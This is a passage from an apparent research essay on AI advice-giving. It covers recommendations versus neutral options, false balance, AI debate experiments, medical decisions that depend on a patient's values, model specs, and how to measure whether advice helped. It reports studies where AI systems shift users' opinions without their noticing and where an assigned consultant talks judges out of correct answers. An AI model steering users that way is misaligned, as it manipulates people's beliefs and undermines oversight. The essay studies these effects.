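The evidence on what people prefer is somewhat different. Dalal and Bonaccio (2010), in *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, compared a recommendation for an option, a recommendation against one, information about the options, advice on how to decide, and emotional support. According to Jarrett's (2010) *How to give advice*, hundreds of students in two studies imagined decisions such as which job to apply for and said how satisfied they would be with each kind of help. When the help came from a friend, they consistently preferred information. In the second study, it came from an expert they had asked. They again preferred information, but also welcomed a direct recommendation, especially about investing an inheritance.

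*Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) examined advisors who explain the options and then leave the choice to the other person. It reported six experiments with 3,867 participants, and most of the scenarios involved a hard choice, such as one between two medical procedures. The advisor either recommended an option or told participants to follow their own preferences.

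In the first experiment, participants rated the doctor who recommended a procedure as more helpful (4.6 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale) and more competent (5.1 against 4.7) than the doctor who left the choice open, but equally ethical. In another experiment, participants compared the two kinds of doctor side by side, and 67.5 percent chose the one who made a recommendation. The preference held even when the patient hadn't asked what to do. It also held when the other advisor went through similar cases and helped the person decide before leaving the choice open, although this narrowed the difference in helpfulness.

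These results are compatible with Dalal and Bonaccio's, because both advisors in Kassirer and colleagues' study gave information. People seem to want information first, and also a recommendation when the choice is hard and the advisor knows more than they do. The last experiment supports the point about recommendations. Participants chose between two raffles for real prizes, and those who found the choice difficult thought better of an expert who recommended one. Those who found it easy did not, and sometimes preferred to be left to decide.

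The order of information and advice may also matter. Sheikh and Sunstein (2019), in *Respecting Autonomy*, surveyed 508 people about a doctor's advice on antibiotics for a sore throat that didn't need them. According to the paper's full title, information followed by opinion is more effective than the reverse. Sivaraman and colleagues propose the opposite order for physicians, with the recommendation at the top and further options on request, but they haven't tested it.

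These preferences don't show that a recommendation improves decisions. In the medical scenarios neither procedure was objectively better, and the two raffles had the same expected value, so no advisor could have helped participants make a better choice. Participants' opinions of the raffle expert hardly depended on whether they won or lost. Yet in the experiment with extra guidance, more than 90% of those who received a recommendation followed it.

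Ratings can also miss real differences. The physicians in the sepsis experiment rated the three formats as about equally usable, although they made better decisions with a recommendation than with options to avoid. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three comparably good stocks, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, 59 percent reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35 percent otherwise, but ratings of the AI did not detectably change.

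### When two sides look equal

When the evidence favours one side, a balanced presentation can also mislead readers about how much experts agree. Journalists call it false balance when a report gives two views equal room although nearly all experts hold one of them. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether giving readers exact figures on expert opinion prevents this.

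In one experiment, 393 people read a statement about economics and saw what share of a panel of leading economists agreed with it. The economists largely agreed on two statements. For example, 93 percent agreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel economy rules for cars, and 2 percent disagreed. They were divided on two others, such as whether a higher minimum wage would noticeably reduce jobs for low-skilled workers. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side.

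The two comments made people see less agreement on the statements where the economists largely agreed. People who read the comments were also less inclined to say that there was enough agreement on those statements to guide government policy. The comments made little difference to perceived agreement on the other statements. Showing the percentages before or after the comments made no detectable difference to perceived agreement.

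Koehler had already found the same effect with film reviews. Participants estimated a film's overall score from a count of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Those who also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films they disagreed about. The effect was modest in the first two versions of the experiment and larger in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so read it more closely.

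These experiments measured what people thought the experts believed. They don't show that the comments changed people's own opinions or led to worse decisions. But a user who relies on expert opinion because they can't judge the evidence themselves would be misled in the same way.

Stating the weight of evidence can still help a lot. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2022) found that reading a contrarian's argument lowered people's estimate of the scientific consensus, even when they also read the consensus view. People who then read a statement of where the evidence lies showed no such drop, and some measures rose. Rapp compared the situation to 99 doctors saying that a patient needs surgery and one disagreeing (Northwestern University, 2022).

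This finding and Koehler's can both be right despite their apparent conflict, because the two studies made different comparisons. Imundo and Rapp compared people who had a statement about the evidence with people who didn't. Koehler gave all participants the figures and tested whether two opposing comments weakened the figures' effect. The figures could correct most of the false impression, and the opposing comments could then restore some of it.

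If an AI advisor gives both sides of a question matching paragraphs, adding "most economists agree" may not be enough to show that one side has far more support. A better answer on the carbon tax would begin with the 93 percent, explain their main reason, and then give the objection in one sentence, noting how few economists share it. A list of options has the same weakness if it gives a strong option and a poor one equal space. An estimate beside each option, or a ranking with reasons, would show the user that the options are not equal.

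### Debate and one-sided advocacy

Experiments on AI debate seem to support giving both sides equal room. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer they assign to it, which is wrong half the time.

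*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues later found that without this information advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

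In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested 68 lay judges on claims about Covid-19. Half the judges held mainstream views and half were sceptical. Each judge said whether a claim was true, went through three rounds with either one AI advisor (consultancy) or two (debate), all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent with debate and fell from 61 to 60 percent with consultancy. Most of debate's advantage came from the mainstream judges, whom the consultant often talked out of correct answers. For the sceptical judges, the difference between debate and consultancy was not significant.

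The average for consultancy hides two very different results. Combining the figures that Rahman, Issaka and colleagues published for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge gives the following:

| What the judge heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| One consultant arguing for the truth | 62% | 84% |
| One consultant arguing for a falsehood | 61% | 37% |

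A real advisor normally argues for the answer it thinks is right, so it isn't wrong half the time. If *p* is the share of questions on which the advisor is right, and judges respond as they did here, then:

judges' accuracy with one advisor = 84% × *p* + 37% × (1 − *p*)

Once the advisor is right more than about 70 percent of the time, this exceeds the 70 percent accuracy that judges reached with debate. With an advisor who is right 90 percent of the time, judges would be right 79 percent of the time. The calculation is rough, since a real advisor's arguments may be especially convincing on the claims it gets wrong. But by this calculation, the comparison with consultancy favours debate only if the advisor is often wrong, or if nobody knows how often it is wrong.

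Carro and colleagues ran the newest test, with 507 human participants and Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and consultant. The questions covered ten unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. People who read a debate went from 41 to 58 percent correct, a significant gain, while those who questioned a consultant went from 51 to 49 percent.

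The gain is less clear than it sounds. With two possible answers, a group that starts at 41 percent would improve by 9 points just by guessing at random. The published percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right after the debate, which is not reliably better than guessing, and that the final 9-point gap between debate and consultancy could be due to chance. Participants' confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, however. In the combined debate and group discussion data, 61 percent of all answers after the debate were right, compared with 74 percent of those given with at least 75 percent confidence.

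Debate seems to help and a falsely balanced article seems to harm, even though both give a true and a false claim equal space. One likely reason is that debaters answer each other over several rounds, while Koehler's experts each made one remark that nobody challenged. The comparisons also differ. Hearing both sides is better than hearing one advocate who may have been assigned the false side, but it can be worse than reading an accurate summary of what nearly all experts think.

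### From physicians to lay users

The sepsis experiment is the only one of these studies that compared a recommendation with a list of options and scored the decisions, and 78 percent of its participants called themselves experts in treating sepsis. Adapting advice takes knowledge of the subject. A physician can accept the AI's plan for fluids and change its plan for vasopressors because they know what each does to the patient, whereas a tenant who reads a recommended reply to a landlord may not know which sentence is weak.

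Lay users also follow recommendations far more often than the 27 percent in the sepsis experiment. Jones and colleagues' participants ended up with GPT-5's answer in 83 percent of discussions. If people follow an AI equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, their accuracy is:

share of advice followed × AI's accuracy + share rejected × own accuracy

Someone who would be right 40 percent of the time alone might follow 90 percent of an AI's recommendations. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, this person would be right 85 percent of the time. With advice as poor as the physicians received, they would be right 33 percent of the time, which is worse than with no advice. A single recommendation is therefore a good default for lay users on questions where developers have measured high accuracy, but it is risky elsewhere.

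A list doesn't remove this risk, because picking the best option from it also takes knowledge. Even the physicians did no better with options to consider than without advice. Lay users might gain more from a recommendation that includes conditions for choosing differently, like the conditional plan that many physicians preferred for the woman with the kidney infection. For example, an AI system could tell a traveller, "Take the 5:45. If you have no bag to check and the airport shows a security queue under ten minutes, the 6:15 is fine too." This advice recommends one departure and gives two conditions for taking the later one, which the traveller can check without knowing anything about airports.

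## Taking a side when the choice depends on the user's values

A traveller who knows the length of the security queue can work out whether the 6:15 train leaves enough time, but a patient can't work out from facts alone whether a slightly better chance of survival is worth a lasting side effect. Doctors call such decisions preference-sensitive. *Mind the gap*, a study of prostate cancer decisions, describes them as choices in which two people with the same condition may be better off with different treatments because they care about different things.

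Career moves and political questions both depend on values as well as facts. An advisor can estimate what a promotion pays and how many evenings it takes up, but not how much an evening with the children is worth to the person asking. Even if economists agreed on how many workers a higher minimum wage would help and how many would lose their jobs, voters could still disagree about whether that trade-off is fair. Some philosophers think that moral questions have right answers, but nobody has a set of answers that all sides accept. Researchers therefore can't score an advisor on these questions the way the specialists scored sepsis treatments.

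### Facts and values in one medical choice

Suppose a man with early prostate cancer can choose between surgery and active surveillance, which means regular checks and treatment only if the cancer grows. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and they leave out other effects, such as those on his sex life.

| Outcome over 15 years | Surveillance | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Dies of the cancer | 3 in 100 | 2 in 100 |
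| Has lasting urinary leakage | 8 in 100 | 23 in 100 |

An AI advisor can commit to everything in this table. It can say that surgery lowers the risk of death by one percentage point and raises the risk of leakage by 15 points, and it should keep to those figures if the man objects that surgery "must" be much safer. It can also rule out any third treatment that is worse than both options on survival and on leakage, because that treatment would be the worst choice whatever the man's values.

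What the table can't supply is how bad each outcome would be for this man. Surgery is the better choice for him if:

1 × badness of dying of the cancer > 15 × badness of lasting leakage

He should therefore have surgery if he considers dying of the cancer more than 15 times as bad as leakage. Few people think in such ratios, so the advisor can ask whether he would accept leakage for certain to remove a 7 percent chance of dying of the cancer. The advisor can then commit to recommending surgery if he says yes, or surveillance if he says no.

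The advisor often needs only a rough answer. Suppose the evidence is weak, and surgery might lower the risk of death by between half a percentage point and two points. The threshold then lies between 7.5 and 30. A man whose ratio is about 100 should have surgery wherever the threshold falls in that range, and one whose ratio is about 3 should choose surveillance. Only men whose ratios fall within that range need better evidence or a more careful look at what they want.

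### How recommendations override preferences

Doctors' recommendations strongly influence patients, even when patients would otherwise choose differently. In *The Role of Physicians’ Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002) gave 102 volunteers hypothetical medical scenarios in which one treatment was obviously best for the patient's health. The doctor recommended that treatment, recommended against it, or made no recommendation. Volunteers were less likely to choose the treatment when the doctor recommended against it than when the doctor made no recommendation.

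Some of those volunteers may have deferred because they assumed the doctor knew something the scenario left out, which would be sensible. That explanation works less well when the choice depends on the patient's own preferences. The randomized trial *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally* tested such a choice, and people moved towards an option when the clinician expressed a preference for it. People felt only slightly more able to take part when they were told explicitly that there was a choice and that their views mattered.

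Real prostate cancer patients show a similar pattern. MDedge, a medical news site, reports a study in which Peter Ubel, a physician who studies medical decisions, and colleagues asked men just before their appointment which way they were leaning. Of the 44 who leaned towards surveillance, 55 percent went on to have active treatment, compared with 46 percent of the 119 with no preference and 54 percent of a third group of 118. The third group presumably leaned towards treatment, although the article says they preferred surveillance too. Ubel concluded that the men's leanings had no influence on the treatment they got. But with only 44 men in the first group, the data can't rule out that men who leaned towards treatment were up to about 16 points more likely to get it than men who leaned towards surveillance.

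The doctors' recommendations influenced treatment but weren't based on what the patients wanted. *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making* cites a finding by Scherr and colleagues that recommendations to prostate cancer patients depended mainly on age and on how the tissue looked under a microscope. But in another study, cited in *Influence of Men's Personality and Social Support on Treatment Decision-Making*, men who preferred surveillance were more likely to receive a recommendation for it.

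Doctors' recommendations also differ from what they would want for themselves. Primary care physicians recommended the treatment with the lowest risk of death, but more side effects, more often than they chose it for themselves (amednews, 2011). Ubel, who also led that study, thought that physicians making a recommendation can set aside emotions that would lead them astray. They could equally be giving too little weight to side effects someone else will live with. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, because nobody knows which choice was right for the patient. Ubel's team advised doctors to ask patients about their values before recommending anything.

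A rough calculation shows how much asking that question could help. Suppose surveillance suits 60 percent of patients, 80 percent follow their doctor whether or not the advice suits them, and 75 percent would pick the option that suits them if they decided from the facts alone. If the doctor recommends surveillance to everyone, the share of patients who choose the option that suits them falls from 75 percent to 63 percent (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 75). If the doctor asks first and then recommends the right option for 90 percent of patients, the share rises to 87 percent.

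### Decision aids

Medicine has a tested way to present such choices evenly. A patient decision aid is a pamphlet, video or website that states the decision, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps people work out which of these matter most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions.

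| Outcome, compared with usual care | Effect of decision aids | Studies | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 | High |
| Informed choice that matches the person's values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | Moderate |

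If 40 percent of patients would make an informed choice that matches their values under usual care, the last row implies that 70 percent would with a decision aid. That would be a large gain, but only a tenth of the trials measured it. Because the choice must be informed as well as match the patient's values, some of the increase may come from patients knowing more about the options, not from choosing more in line with what they want.

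The review does not show that patients do better without a recommendation. Usual care often meant general information or nothing at all, so few patients in the comparison groups received a clear recommendation. Cochrane's plain-language summary, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, also explains that the aids are meant to supplement a consultation with a clinician. Many patients who used one would therefore have heard their doctor's opinion afterward. The trials are good evidence for explaining the options and helping people clarify their values, which an AI advisor can do before making a recommendation.

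The aids also cost little time. When patients used one during the consultation, it lasted about a minute and a half longer.

### Advice that depends on what the user wants

Conditional advice lets an advisor commit without choosing the user's values. A simple example is "Take the promotion if you care most about your income, but turn it down if you care most about time with your children."

This wording can lead to bad choices when the options differ much more on one outcome than on the other. Almost everyone cares more about dying than about leakage, so "If you care most about survival, choose surgery" would send nearly all the men in the example to surgery. Surgery would be the wrong choice for many of them, because it adds 15 points of leakage risk for one point of survival. The choice should depend on how much leakage risk a man would accept for that gain in survival, so a better version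 is "If a 1 in 100 improvement in survival is worth a 15 in 100 risk of lasting leakage to you, choose surgery. Otherwise, choose surveillance."

The wording of a condition can also favour one side. "If you want to do everything you can to beat the cancer" and "if you're willing to risk incontinence for a tiny benefit" could both introduce a recommendation of surgery, but different numbers of people will agree with them. Developers could test for this by rewording the conditions and checking whether users with the same values still end up with the same option.

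Some users won't know what they want until they have thought about it, and their answer to a single question about a 7 percent risk may be little more than a guess. An advisor can help by asking about the same trade-off in another way, or by describing an ordinary week with each outcome. If the user's answers conflict, the advisor can say so instead of picking the one that fits its own recommendation.

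Conditional advice helps less when the user is asking about the disputed value itself. "If you believe that a fetus has the same right to life as a newborn, you should oppose most abortions" is sound, but the user probably came to ask whether a fetus has that right. The advisor can still set out the main arguments, show what else each position commits the user to, and correct factual errors on either side.

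### Advisors that share a user's conclusion or reasons

An AI system that knows a user's values still has to decide how to use them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied how people's preferences among advisors depend on whether the recommendation and the reasons each match their values. The 121 participants, from the United States and the United Kingdom, answered a 21-item questionnaire about their values. They then read three AI advisors' replies to each of eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a presentation. For each dilemma, they chose the advisor they would want to ask.

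Take a participant who puts caring for others above achievement. The researchers assumed that this person's values favoured the party.

| What the advisor recommended | Its reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Go to the party | Turning up strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Stay home and prepare | You can't be a good friend if you overextend yourself | 40% |

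Park and colleagues conclude that people seeking advice prefer an advisor who reasons from their values but recommends the opposite of what those values favor. A simpler explanation for that advisor's lead is that the other two advisors made the same recommendation, so they split the choices of everyone who liked it. Participants who considered only the recommendation and had no preference between the two options would have picked the leading advisor half the time. In the study, 60 percent of choices went to the two advisors whose recommendation fitted the person's measured values.

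The first two rows are the cleanest test of whether reasons matter, because the recommendation is the same in both. They differ by two points, which is well within chance. The study had no advisor that recommended the opposite decision for reasons the participant didn't share, so it can't show whether shared reasons make an unwelcome recommendation easier to accept. Participants also never said what they would have done, and the questionnaire may have misclassified some of them.

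In the later part of the study, participants considered new tasks, such as handling a conflict with someone close, and could refuse all three advisors. They refused in 12 percent of cases when the advisor would only advise them, in 27 percent when it would draft a message for them to check, and in 38 percent when it would act for them. The 12 and 38 percent figures come from the same six situations, but the drafting tasks were different. Participants who put one value far above its rival were more likely to refuse advice and drafts. A system that has learned a user's values therefore shouldn't assume that the user wants it to act on those values.

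### AI systems that favour one side

An AI system can influence opinions without recommending anything. Park and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). People wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions affected both the posts and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards. Krügel and colleagues found a similar influence on moral judgments in their trolley experiments, and most participants didn't notice it.

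Listing options doesn't remove this kind of influence. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* describes how doctors who offer a list can still limit the patient's choice by signalling a preference or arguing against one of the options. An AI system could do the same by giving one side more vivid examples. A rule against stating opinions may not prevent this, so a developer who wants a balanced system has to measure whether users' opinions shift after they talk to it.

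### When neutrality looks evasive

People often distrust a speaker who declines to take a side. *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) reports 11 experiments on this with 4,383 participants. In one, 301 people read about a public figure who was asked a contentious question, such as whether a town should take down its Confederate statues. The figure called the issue "very complex" and declined to take a side. Participants then guessed the figure's real view on a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative).

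Participants' average guess about the figure's position was +1.11 when the audience was mostly liberal and −0.89 when it was mostly conservative. They evidently reasoned that someone who agreed with the audience would have said so. Across the experiments, declining to take a side could damage trust even more than openly disagreeing with the observer.

This happened only when the silence seemed strategic. People did not distrust speakers who seemed to hold a genuine middle position or had no reason to manage their image.

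Research by Gabrielle Adams and colleagues found similar results, with one exception. *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in 11 studies, people were sceptical of those who claimed to be neutral and thought them about as immoral as someone with the opposing view. But Rotman, the University of Toronto's business school, reports that participants rated people who opted out of the conversation altogether about as moral as people who agreed with them. This is hard to reconcile with Silver and Shaw's results, since their speakers also refused to answer. Perhaps it matters whether the speaker is avoiding one awkward question or politics in general.

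Wallace, a researcher interviewed in Emory Business' *The Hidden Costs of Staying Neutral*, finds that some people consistently prefer neutral speakers and are more easily persuaded by them.

All these speakers were human, and people may see an AI system's motives differently. A chatbot has no career to protect, but its developer has an obvious reason not to offend customers on any side. So a user who has just given an opinion may take "there are many perspectives" as polite disagreement. That might be why Sun and Wang's neutral-toned chatbot seemed less authentic when it kept giving both sides, although nobody asked the participants whether they suspected a hidden opinion.

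If strategic silence is the problem, an advisor should explain why it is holding back and apply the same rule to everyone. "I don't recommend a side on abortion to anyone, because the answer depends on moral views that people reasonably disagree about" invites less suspicion than "It's complicated." The advisor can also answer every factual part of the question directly, which a speaker with something to hide would be less likely to do.

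### The case for committing

One argument for taking a side is candour, since users are better off knowing if an AI system's answers lean one way. Declining to judge can also mislead, because people may take it to mean that the arguments are equally strong. *Pretending To Be Wise*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, argues that neutrality is itself a definite judgment about where the balance of evidence lies, and can be wrong like any other. The best reply is that an advisor can decline to recommend a side without claiming that the sides are equal, as long as it says so. It is also doubtful that a language model's lean counts as its view, when rewording the question may reverse it.

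Committing is also useful. Experiments by Kassirer and colleagues showed that people facing a hard choice tend to want a recommendation, and *The impact of a physician's recommendation* cites evidence that patients who don't get one can be less satisfied and less certain about their decision. But the same paper cites evidence that patients can also be dissatisfied when a recommendation overrides what they wanted. A conditional recommendation meets most of the need for guidance with less of this risk.

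Some choices that seem to reflect a person's values are really mistakes, and an advisor who stays neutral leaves them uncorrected. *In the Literature* (2002), a column in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, describes an example from Ubel. The polio vaccine of the 1970s occasionally caused polio, but a child was ten times as likely to catch the disease naturally. Some parents still refused the vaccine because they didn't want to be responsible for their child's suffering.

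Vaccinating and refusing both carry a risk of polio, so how bad a parent thinks polio is doesn't affect the choice. A parent who cares only about whether the child gets polio should vaccinate. But some people sincerely believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so their refusal may follow from a moral principle. An advisor can state firmly that refusing carries ten times the risk, then ask whether the parent, on reflection, would accept that extra risk to avoid causing the harm themselves.

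A stated recommendation also gives users something to argue with. If an advisor says "choose surveillance, because leakage would spoil the cycling you told me about", a man who has given up cycling can reject both the reason and the conclusion. He is much less likely to notice that a supposedly neutral list described surveillance in more favorable words. This assumes that people examine the reasons they see, which is optimistic. In the second trolley experiment, removing the reasons did not detectably change how many people followed the advice.

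### The case for presenting balance

The first argument for balance is autonomy, because the patient, not the advisor, has to live with the leakage or the cancer. Most patients also want a say. Ihrig, Maatouk and colleagues (2020), in *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded*, pooled surveys of 7,169 patients and found that 62 percent wanted to decide together with their doctor, 32 percent wanted an active role and only 5 percent a passive one.

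Those figures are also the best argument against an advisor giving only the facts and leaving the user to decide. The largest group wanted neither to be told what to do nor to decide alone. Ubel thinks doctors should advise rather than command. A patient who hears a recommendation and the reasons for it, and has a real chance to refuse, has still made the choice. The more strongly the recommendation influences the patient, the less real that chance is, so the advisor should ask about values before it states a preference.

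The argument from scale applies much more to AI advisors than to doctors. Suppose 1,000 doctors each lean slightly towards surgery or surveillance, independently of one another, and each lean shifts the choices of that doctor's patients by 10 percentage points. The leans mostly cancel out, so the average shift across all patients is typically about 0.3 points (10 divided by the square root of 1,000). If all those patients consult one AI system with the same slight lean, their choices shift by 10 points in the same direction. A shift of that size on a political question could decide an election.

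Human advisors' leanings aren't fully independent. *Influence of Men's Personality* reports that urologists often recommend surgery while radiation oncologists prefer radiation. It also cites a study of 85,088 men with early prostate cancer that found a strong association between the specialist a man saw and the treatment he got. Some of those men may have picked the specialist because they already wanted the treatment. Still, a patient can see both specialists and hear them disagree, while asking the same AI system twice doesn't offer that protection.

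Scale is a weaker argument against conditional advice, which leads people with different values to different choices. It also isn't a reason to avoid committing on questions of fact. If a system that millions of people use corrects a false belief about vaccines, the benefit is as widespread as the harm from a bias would be. The concern about scale applies mainly to unconditional recommendations on questions of value, and to slanted presentation that users can't detect.

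The remaining argument for balance is that nobody has the authority to settle contested values for everyone, least of all a company that trains a model. This is persuasive on abortion, but deciding which questions count as contested is also a value judgment. Almost nobody wants an AI advisor to give a balanced answer on whether slavery was wrong, and people disagree about which other questions belong in that category. A developer that makes balance the default still has to make that judgment, but it can publish which questions it treats as contested so that people can object.

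### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them bear directly on advice that depends on the user's values. Honesty and transparency include being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). A system could follow both by committing to the figures for surgery and then helping the man work out what he wants.

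The five values don't determine when a model should go further and recommend something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, on a 2025 version, OpenAI asked its models not to steer users with an agenda of their own.

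OpenAI has also tested ChatGPT for political bias. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a news report on that research, lists the behaviours the company was trying to reduce: acting as if the model had personal political opinions, amplifying the user's emotional language, and covering only one side of a contested topic. The article criticizes OpenAI for never defining bias. Still, outsiders can check for these behaviours more easily than they can check a general promise of objectivity.

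Anthropic draws the line between facts and values more explicitly. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, it asks Claude to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. Anthropic also argues that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing so. It treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty.

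The companies seem to differ most on what a model should say about itself. OpenAI's tests penalise ChatGPT for acting as though it has political opinions. Anthropic allows Claude to say that it has a view but decline to share it. Silver and Shaw's results suggest that users who hear this may guess that Claude's view is the opposite of their own. Denying any view prevents that guess only if users believe the denial, and the denial is misleading if the model's answers lean one way. Researchers could test this by giving people the same balanced answer from a model that either withholds its view or denies having one, then asking what they think the model really favours.

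Published rules are also an imperfect guide to how models behave. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI has acknowledged its current models don't yet fully follow the new Model Spec, and that the company is looking for training methods to improve this.

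## How to measure whether advice improved a decision

Whatever rules a developer writes for its models, it still has to find out whether their advice improves people's decisions. It can most easily record whether users follow the advice, trust the system and enjoy using it, but none of these measures shows whether users made better decisions.

Take 100 decisions with two options each, in which an AI system recommends the right option 80 times. Two groups of users each follow it 70 times, but not on the same decisions. With only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation ends up with the right answer, so:

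right decisions = right recommendations followed + wrong recommendations rejected

| | Right recommendations followed (of 80) | Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 56 | 14 | 62 |
| Second group | 66 | 4 | 82 |

The system influenced both groups equally, but the second group made 20 more right decisions than the first. The first group would have done better by copying every recommendation, which would have given it 80 right decisions. If similar users would make 65 right decisions without advice, the advice lowered the first group's total by three and raised the second group's by 17.

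### What trust and satisfaction miss

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A user may follow a system they distrust because they have nothing better.

Trust doesn't predict influence very well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between trusting an AI system and following its recommendations was 0.43, so trust accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in how much people followed them. Participants who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the system less. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If distrust prompts checking, a developer who raises trust without raising accuracy could make decisions worse.

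Satisfaction can mislead in the same way, even when it comes from a sensible practice such as asking users what they want. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people plans for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock that someone could install within a week. The AI assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences. Two of the three plans each person saw broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling the installation in two weeks.

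| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted sound plans unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty plans unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made participants more satisfied and more willing to accept the plans that followed. The gap between their acceptance of sound and faulty plans hardly changed, going from 22 points to 24. Participants could also ask for changes to a sound plan as a matter of taste, so rejecting one wasn't always a mistake. Still, if an advisor asks about a user's values before recommending anything, the user will probably check its answer less carefully.

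*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) classified users' replies in 489,283 real exchanges with AI systems. When the system had said something users could check, they questioned or disputed it in 28.7 percent of their replies. Chat records like these don't show which users ended up with the right answer, or who looked it up elsewhere without saying so.

The AI system's accuracy alone also doesn't show whether its advice improved a decision. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a study in which models that did well on standard tests faltered with real users, who often didn't know what information to provide and struggled to tell good information from bad.

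### Measures for questions with a right answer

A researcher who wants to score decisions needs an answer key. It can come from later events, from a document such as a tenancy agreement, or from specialists who rate the options in advance, as in the sepsis experiment. The most basic measure is then:

accuracy gain = share of decisions right with advice − share right without advice

An accuracy gain doesn't show how the advice helped. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, split the effect into two rates, which require a first answer from the user before the advice appears:

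errors corrected = wrong first answers changed to match right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

right answers kept = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Someone who copies every answer corrects all of their initial errors when the advice is right, but keeps none of their initial right answers when the advice is wrong. Someone who ignores the advice does the reverse. Both rates leave out cases where the user and the advisor already agreed, because even a user who never read the advice would seem to follow it in those cases.

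Researchers can measure a user's discrimination as the difference between two rates of following:

discrimination = share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

In the example of 100 decisions, the first group followed 70 percent of the right recommendations and 70 percent of the wrong ones, so its discrimination was zero. The second group followed 82.5 percent of the right recommendations and 20 percent of the wrong ones, so its discrimination was 62.5 points. If researchers recorded people's answers before they saw the advice, they can calculate discrimination using only the cases where the first answer and the advice disagreed. In those cases, discrimination equals the percentage of wrong first answers that people corrected plus the percentage of right first answers that they kept, minus 100. People who always follow the advice and people who always ignore it both score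 zero.

People's decisions can become more accurate without people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of decisions in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2 to 4 percentage points. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. Following advice more often, whether or not it is right, helps only while the advisor is usually right.

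*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off. Participants corrected more of their errors when explanations included examples than when they only listed the features behind the AI's answer, but they also kept fewer of their right answers when the AI was wrong. If the study had reported only how often participants corrected their errors, the examples would have looked like a clear improvement.

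Decision quality also includes how sure the user is at the end. A tenant who is 55 percent sure of winning should look for more information before going to court, while one who is rightly 95 percent sure can go ahead. The Brier score measures this final confidence:

Brier score = average of (stated probability of being right − outcome)²

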